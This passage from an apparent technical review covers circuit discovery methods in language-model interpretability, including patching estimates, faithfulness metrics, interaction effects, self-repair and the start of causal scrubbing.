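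Better estimates can change which heads a circuit includes. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th on the IOI task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

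The correction is harder to justify for attention heads because of the compute it needs. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt, and they report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used exact patching on every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, which took 97 minutes on their slowest task. The two set-ups differ, but a researcher who doubts the estimate for a particular head can usually patch that head exactly.

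### Choosing the unit

The result also depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts. If the parts are whole attention heads, the circuit includes everything each head does, even when only some of its output matters to the task. It also includes all of each head's outgoing connections, so it can't leave out an irrelevant edge between two important heads.

Mueller and colleagues compared circuits made of whole heads and MLPs with circuits made of edges, using a measure of mismatch between circuit and model on which 0 is perfect. With integrated gradients, the circuits of heads and MLPs scored 0.27 for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, while those made of edges scored 0.03. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.19 and 0.01. They attribute the gap to size, since each head or MLP adds so many edges that the circuit can't be as sparse.

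Neurons and sparse autoencoder features divide the network more finely. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, leaving a remainder. Dropping the remainder damages the model before the test begins, but always keeping it gives the circuit information that no feature explains. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) treats the remainder as a component with its own score, which at least shows how much the circuit relies on it.

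A statement such as "the circuit is 1% of the network" means little unless the unit is specified. For example, the 68 edges that ACDC kept are 0.2% of all edges, but they touch a much larger share of the heads. Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges to make sizes comparable. A whole head counts as all its outgoing edges, and one of the 768 numbers in its output vector counts as 1/768 of them.

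### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for measuring how good a circuit is. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and mean ablation removes the information in everything else under study. F(M) is the same average for the full model, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of components K.

| Criterion | Requirement |
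|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) |
| Completeness | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K taken from the circuit |
| Minimality | For every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit components such that removing v as well as K changes F considerably |

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model only when both are intact, so a circuit can pass this test without including the backup name movers. Completeness compares the two after the same heads have been removed from both. If the researcher removes the name movers, the full model can still do the task, but a circuit without the backups can't. Minimality also allows for backups, because a head can qualify for the circuit even if removing it makes a difference only after other heads are gone.

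Completeness and minimality are much harder to test than faithfulness. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

Faithfulness is usually a percentage. The full model's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, and the circuit alone reaches about 3.10, which gives

3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

Mueller and colleagues use a formula that also takes account of the score with everything ablated, F(∅):

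faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If ablating everything lowered the logit difference to −2, the same circuit would score (3.10 + 2) / (3.56 + 2) = 92%. The score would be higher only because the scale would start from a lower point.

### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any faithfulness score, including the type of ablation and whether to ablate components or edges. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices. They then retested the IOI circuit under different conditions.

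| Change to the original test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
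| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the test closest to their claim ablates individual edges at specific token positions. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Miller and colleagues argue that seeing such a result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

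The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have a logit difference close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.8. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.0 / 2.1 = 95%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 80% and 400%, which average to 240%.

A circuit can also have a good average score despite large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a method called Adversarial Circuit Evaluation searches for such cases and has found inputs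 on which published circuits behave differently from the full model.

The type of ablation can determine which circuit is right. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries the position of each token. Swapping in that edge's activations from another prompt leaves the position information unchanged, so the model still works and the circuit can omit the edge. Setting the edge to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to include it.

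This explains one of ACDC's apparent failures. Conmy and colleagues had counted that edge as part of the correct circuit, but their search swapped activations between prompts, which gave no evidence that the edge mattered. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. In the IOI task, zero ablation likewise tests the part of the model that makes it output a name at all, while mean ablation does not.

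*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), by Claudia Shi and colleagues, replaces a single score with statistical tests of three properties. Preservation means that the circuit keeps the model's behaviour, localization means that the behaviour depends on the circuit, and minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous parts. Testing these separately is useful because a circuit can preserve a behaviour that the rest of the network could also produce. Researchers still have to justify their choice of ablation, because a statistical test can't show which one is appropriate.

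### Circuits that change with the prompts

The search can also be unstable. Maxime Méloux and colleagues treated EAP-IG as a statistical estimator, whose results vary with the data. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team found that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits, even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

An edge's EAP-IG score can change sign between samples of prompts, so that the edge seems to help the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple remedy from one of the competing teams, which drew repeated samples from the training prompts, scored the edges on each one, and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent.

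Anani and colleagues extend this kind of resampling to obtain a guarantee. They delete each prompt with probability p, run any discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it enters the circuit in more than a set share t of the runs, allowing for sampling error, and as outside the circuit if it stays out in more than that share. They leave the undecided components out of the circuit.

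With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision would remain the same after any r changes to the set of prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The number r follows from the two settings:

r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Raising p to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five changes, but each run then uses only about a tenth of the prompts, so large prompt sets are much easier to certify.

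In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were much smaller than those from EAP-IG alone. On the IOI task, both reached 100% accuracy, but EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges and the certified circuit needed 12.9%. On the task with years, EAP-IG needed 4% and the certified circuit 1%. On IOI prompts from a different distribution, EAP-IG needed 80% and the certified circuit 48.7%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and t for each language task and reported the best setting, so these results may somewhat overstate the gains.

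Anani and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the circuit wouldn't change if a few prompts did. It doesn't establish their claim that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept", because a stable circuit can still be wrong. If all the prompts share a quirk, the smaller samples share it too, and the method can certify components that respond only to the quirk. If the underlying method gives a saturated head a score of zero every time, the head's exclusion from the circuit will be certified too.

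### How the methods compare

MIB is a benchmark for comparing circuit discovery methods. It covers the IOI task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the parts of a model, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% to the whole network. It then replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from another prompt.

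Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1, and 0 is perfect. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CPR is best for circuits that perform the task strongly, while CMD is best for circuits that behave like the model, including the parts of the model that work against the right answer.

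This table shows CMD for circuits made of edges, with results from Mueller and colleagues and from Arad and colleagues. ARC Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
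| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Filtering of unstable edges, with improved selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not run |

Several methods are nearly perfect on the IOI task, so it no longer separates them well. On the science questions, plain EAP did better than either version of EAP-IG, and none came close to 0. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, although it measures every effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

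A low CMD doesn't prove that a method found the right edges, since different circuits can score equally well. To check the edges directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how well each method's ranking separated the circuit's edges from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activation version of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28.

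Newer methods learn the ranking by gradient descent. Matryoshka Attribution, from Arora and colleagues, repeatedly picks a random circuit size, keeps that many of the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking to improve the result. They report that it leads MIB's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of only 1, though. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Circuits can do this by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, even though these are part of how the model works. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that high scores at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others, and that large circuits dominate CPR. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 in CPR from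 circuits that contain between half the network and all of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores groups of components together. Across twelve combinations of model and task, this time with circuits made of whole components, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. They found that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from overshooting the model. But it still scored better on a summary measure that ignores overshoot and gives more weight to small circuits. The best method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a small circuit that performs the task or one that reproduces the model's behaviour.

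Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed each circuit from the model and measured the damage to the task it was supposed to explain and to other tasks. For four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on damage to the intended task. But for three of the five, removing its top-ranked heads damaged the other tasks more on average than the intended one. The same heads kept appearing in the circuits for different tasks, so EAP-IG had probably found heads that the model uses for many purposes.

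## Interactions that tests of single components miss

Exact patching, attribution patching and ACDC all test the parts of a network one at a time. This works well when each part's contribution doesn't depend on the other parts, but it can fail completely when it does.

Suppose that ten components make up the whole mechanism behind a network's answer. All ten are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the network answers correctly exactly when at least six are on. Noising up to four components leaves at least six on, so a researcher could try all 385 groups of one to four components without changing the answer. Denoising any of the 637 groups of one to five components in the corrupted run would also leave the answer wrong, because at most five would be on.

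ACDC does better, because components it has already removed stay out while it tests the next one. It would remove four components without breaking the answer, then keep the other six because removing any one of them would break it. Those six produce the right answer on their own and all are needed, so the circuit looks both faithful and minimal. But 210 different sets of six would pass the same tests, and the order of testing decides which set ACDC returns. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would expose the problem, because removing one of the six from both the circuit and the full network breaks the circuit but not the network, which still has nine components on.

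The example is deliberately extreme. Real components are rarely either fully on or fully off, and the logit difference often shows a partial loss. In the example, testing each component alone shows no effect because a threshold lies between the components and the measured output.

Circuit searches can return different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The 75 circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one kind of token usually worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou, Niu and colleagues suggest that redundant paths make many edges individually dispensable, so a greedy search ends up with one of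 several equivalent circuits.

### The interaction term

Noising and denoising disagree because they measure different quantities. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive both quantities from four runs of the network. In their notation, a is the clean input, a′ is the corrupted input, M is the component and Y is the output measure.

| Run | Input | Value of the component | Output |
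|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(a) |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(a′) |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

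INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. The names can be confusing because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following a later convention, call the PIE.

The interaction effect (INT) arises because information can bypass any component through the residual stream. When a researcher patches an attention head, the stream and the other heads in that layer still carry information from the original input. Later layers receive the sum of this information and the patched output. Since these layers are nonlinear, the effect of the patched output depends on the rest of the sum.

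Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in whatever bypasses it, and H̄ is the Hessian of the output measure, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both inputs. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the two effects, as they do when they respond linearly. Similar prompts make both changes small, which tends to make INT small as well.

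INT is also mostly absent from transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so different variables rarely mix. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was negligible for every component and every pair of inputs. Researchers often test circuit discovery methods on such models because they know the correct circuit in advance, but a method can succeed there without having to handle interactions.

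In trained models, the choice of direction can change which heads seem important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by NIE and by PIE and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the prompt used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15 when the prompt used unrelated names.

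Using very similar prompts only partly solves the problem. Swapping the names nearly eliminates INT on the IOI task, but all four induction heads then rank outside the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names. Noising misses these heads when the names are swapped because nearly all of their effect comes from interactions.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

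The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
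| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head under denoising, but noising it makes the model slightly better at the task, so a researcher who only used noising would list it among the most harmful heads.

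Conversely, the S-inhibition and induction heads matter a great deal in the clean run but do almost nothing when a researcher restores them one at a time. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so the other heads have no repetition to detect or pass on.

These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its average.

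### Patching several components together

A circuit is a claim about a group of components, and their individual scores don't determine what happens when a researcher patches the whole group. Let Y(C) be the output of the clean run when the researcher noises every component in the set C, and let Y(∅) be the output of the untouched clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the NIEs of the components in C + sum of xINT(T) over every group T of two or more components in C

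The cross-interaction xINT is the part of a group's joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. For two components, it is

xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone. In a task where GPT-2 small has to continue a year, noising one early MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and noising another lowered it by 0.517. Noising both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, so testing them separately understates their combined effect.

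The next table shows these quantities for some simple arrangements in which the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | NIE | PIE | INT | xINT of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two components needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Either of two components enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two components that each add half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| At least six of ten components needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
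| Component that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

INT and xINT have opposite signs in the AND and OR arrangements, which is easy to overlook when comparing results. The last two rows are identical, so even a researcher who runs both noising and denoising, calculates INT and tests every pair can't distinguish a component of the six-of-ten mechanism from one that does nothing.

In that mechanism, the smallest groups with a nonzero interaction have five components. There are 252 such groups, each with an xINT of 1. But noising all ten components changes the output by only 1, so the terms for larger groups must add up to −251. The decomposition is exact, but its individual terms can be hard to interpret.

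Cross-interactions are large in the IOI circuit too. Noising its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Noising the circuit alone also caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is also noised. These heads therefore support the correct name when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is noised.

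### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that comparing what happens with and without a cause can miss real causes. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, removing just one would not have saved the window. This is called overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the usual definition, which is that the causes are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, one stone breaks the window just before the other arrives. Only the first stone is a cause, but without it the second would have broken the window.

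Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that both problems arise in neural networks and therefore affect any method that intervenes on components one by one. The neurons in an MLP layer all act at once, and some probably have similar effects. Researchers can also remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without much loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common. Mueller treats the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption, because the name movers normally produce the answer and the backups take over only if the name movers fail.

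Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues complicate this account. If a backup contributes only when the name movers fail, noising it should do more damage once they are gone. The effect of noising changed by at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that resemble name movers, and rose by 0.10 for the fourth, 10.6. The first three seem to contribute about as much whether or not the name movers are present.

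Two backups that don't closely resemble name movers changed the most. Removing the name movers raised the NIE of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31. It also raised the NIE of head 11.2, which favours the first "John", from −0.36 to 0.24, so that head hurts performance in the intact model but improves it after the removal. These two heads account for about four-fifths of the total gain across the eight backups.

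"Backup" is a reasonable description of the group, which does compensate as a whole, but a poor one for several of its members. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

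### How widespread self-repair is

Researchers use "self-repair" for any change in later components that makes up for an ablation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) after ablating whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, on prompts about facts. They also showed with a toy model that a null result can have two quite different causes. Suppose that a component x normally equals its input u, and the output is

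y = x + f(x, u)

In a simple example, the output is x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response to it. If f always equals −x, the later component cancels x, and the output is 0 both before and after a researcher sets x to 0. In a second case, x normally equals u, and f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is set to 0. The output is then u both before and after. Ablating x has no effect in either case, even though x normally produces the output in the second.

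Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They ablated every attention head in Pythia-1B separately across 1 million tokens of its training data, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is how much the head itself adds to that logit without going through later components:

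self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model sizes and families. The repair was rarely complete, and its extent varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcorrected and the model did better without the head. An average, such as the 70% recovery that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, is therefore a poor guide to any particular head or prompt.

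Some of the repair happens without any component responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. When a head's output goes straight to this last step, the change is

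change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss expected from the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair. The type of ablation also matters. They ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scaling factor fell on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zero. They trace another part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what a head writes and erase less when the head is ablated. These neurons differ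 between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

### Standby parts or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a component that seems to compensate for an ablation was already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model. The ablation removes the signal it was opposing and so releases it, like a counterweight.

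They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal from 1 (the clean run) through 0 (the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart) to −1 (the counterpart's value). At each strength, they measured the contribution E of neurons and other directions downstream.

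A standby component should contribute nothing new until the signal becomes weak enough, then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

E(λ) = baseline + γλ

Of the 81 downstream directions examined, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, indicating a counterweight. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response checked, but the values used came from matched statements, which do not necessarily shorten the residual stream as ablation with unrelated text often does.

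A researcher can detect a counterweight in the intact model because it pushes against the right answer. This doesn't work for a component that is completely dormant. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component.

The evidence for counterweights is strong on the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Other tasks may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens lost nearly all their effect, which fits the counterweight account. Backup heads also contributed more. They did not respond when the experimenters cut only the direct input from the retrieval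 heads, so a simple link between the two can't explain the increase.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to deal with redundancy by classifying the connections in a circuit. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. As in the two-component circuits, only noising finds every edge of an AND gate, and only denoising finds every edge of an OR gate. Either method finds every edge of an ADDER gate.

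They test completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how badly the model then performs. As a result, the minimum requirements for a faithful circuit differ from those for a complete one.

| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One |
| OR | One | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

A search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop all but one edge of every OR gate. Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search, with each keeping about the same number of edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates.

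The labels were checked on the IOI task by removing one or two edges from the same gate. Removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single edge from an OR gate made little difference, and removing two edges from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates mostly connected heads with the same function, while the AND gates connected heads with different functions.

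Combining the two searches also made circuits more complete. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit with the same number of edges found by noising alone. Repeated searches produced more similar circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two ACDC circuits differed on about 22 fewer edges on average. Faithfulness hardly changed, which Chen and colleagues say makes it difficult to prove their circuits superior.

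The approach still works only when the redundancy has a simple form. Suppose ACDC tests the ten components of the six-of-ten mechanism in order. With noising, it drops components 1 to 4 and keeps 5 to 10. With denoising, it drops components 1 to 5, because restoring them does not change the answer, and keeps 6 to 10. The rule then assigns component 5 to an AND gate and components 6 to 10 to an ADDER gate, and it misses components 1 to 4, although all ten have the same role.

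### The cost of trying every combination

Testing every combination would reveal all such mechanisms, but there are too many combinations to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 481 million groups of five. At 1,000 runs per second, testing the groups of five would take more than five days for a single pair of prompts. The heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. The model's 32,000 edges form even more combinations, with about 512 million pairs.

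Random sampling doesn't help much either. If the six-of-ten mechanism were hidden among the 144 heads, only 252 of the possible groups of five, about one in 1.9 million, would break it. Larger random groups would break it more often, but noising 70 heads would probably disrupt many other things, and the researcher would still have to work out which heads were responsible.

### Many small effects

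A search can also miss most of a mechanism when its components don't interact. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4, with two heads contributing 0.5 each and 300 neurons contributing 0.01 each. A researcher who discards every component with an effect below 0.02 will keep the two heads and lose three-quarters of the logit difference. Every measurement is correct, but the researcher has ignored 300 small effects that add up to 3.

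The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit may be a real example. Their joint effect of 1.44 averages about 0.012 per head, although it is probably spread unevenly among them and includes interactions. The later MLPs may be another example, since the model still works when any one of them is removed but not when all of them are.

Researchers can detect the problem by removing all the discarded components together. If the joint effect is large and close to the sum of the individual effects, the threshold for keeping a component was too high. If it differs greatly from the sum, the components interact.

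*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal pushes a model's output into a chosen category. Fifty of the 54 sets contained at least two heads, and in none of these did removing a single head produce the result. The largest set, in Llama-2-7B-chat, had 276 heads. All of them were necessary, largely because the method kept discarding heads from the set as long as the result survived. In a separate, more informative measurement, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly with the heads removed and 8 with all of them restored. Restoring only the best single head among those tested raised the median to 5.5.

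### Partial remedies

Running both noising and denoising is the improvement that needs the least extra compute, at one more patched run per component. It gives the interaction term (INT) and reveals simple AND and OR arrangements that one direction would miss. It can't reveal a mechanism in which no single-component patch has an effect in either direction.

Grouping components by role makes it practical to test larger combinations, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. The seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit form only 21 pairs, compared with 325 pairs of individual heads. But the researcher needs to know the roles first, and some behaviours may not divide into clear roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that if a function is spread diffusely across components, the interactions between them will be mixtures that are hard to interpret.

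Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from one known group of components and searches for others that become important when that group is removed. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining component twice, once with the known group present and once with it removed, and ranks the components by how much the effect increases. This increase captures every interaction between a component and the removed group, so the method does not have to test each combination, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of components.

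On the IOI task, this ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues removed groups of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across twelve further cases, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

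Conditional co-ablation would also work on the six-of-ten mechanism if the researcher first removed four of the ten components, because each of the other six would then be essential. If the researcher removed only three, removing any one of the remaining seven would still have no effect. Since removing any of the ten alone has no effect, the researcher would need some other reason to choose those four.

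Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using interactions as a diagnostic. A large INT indicates that a component's score depends heavily on the prompts and on the rest of the model, and its sign can suggest whether the component depends on others or overlaps with them. But the sign alone is ambiguous. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. A small INT is weaker evidence than a large one, because interactions among larger groups can remain hidden. To test for those without trying every combination, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the whole mechanism that specifies which activations can change together, as causal scrubbing requires.

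## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole hypothesis at once

Causal scrubbing starts from a complete hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour. The researcher works out which activations could change without hurting performance if the hypothesis were true, then changes all of them in the same run. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or leaves something out.

### What the researcher has to specify

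Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as three things:

- **A computational graph of the network.** Its nodes are computations, such as attention heads, and its arrows show which outputs feed into which later computations.
- **An interpretation graph.** This is usually much smaller, and its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a name has occurred before.
- **A map between them.** It assigns each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Any network node or arrow that the map leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis.

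The researcher can rewrite the network's graph in any way that leaves its output the same on every input in the dataset. Suppose they think that an MLP approximates a simple function f. They can write its output as

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

and treat the second term, the error of the approximation, as unimportant.

The map pairs each variable with an activation but doesn't specify how the activation encodes it. The test therefore relies on the weaker claim that if two inputs give a variable the same value, the researcher should be able to swap the corresponding activations without harming the behaviour.

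### The algorithm

The researcher chooses a dataset and a measure of performance, usually the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its label, the right answer.
2. Starting at the output, look at each node that feeds into the current one.
3. If the hypothesis treats that node as important, draw a random input that gives its variable the same value as the reference input does. Use this as the reference for the node, and repeat from step 2 for everything that feeds into it.
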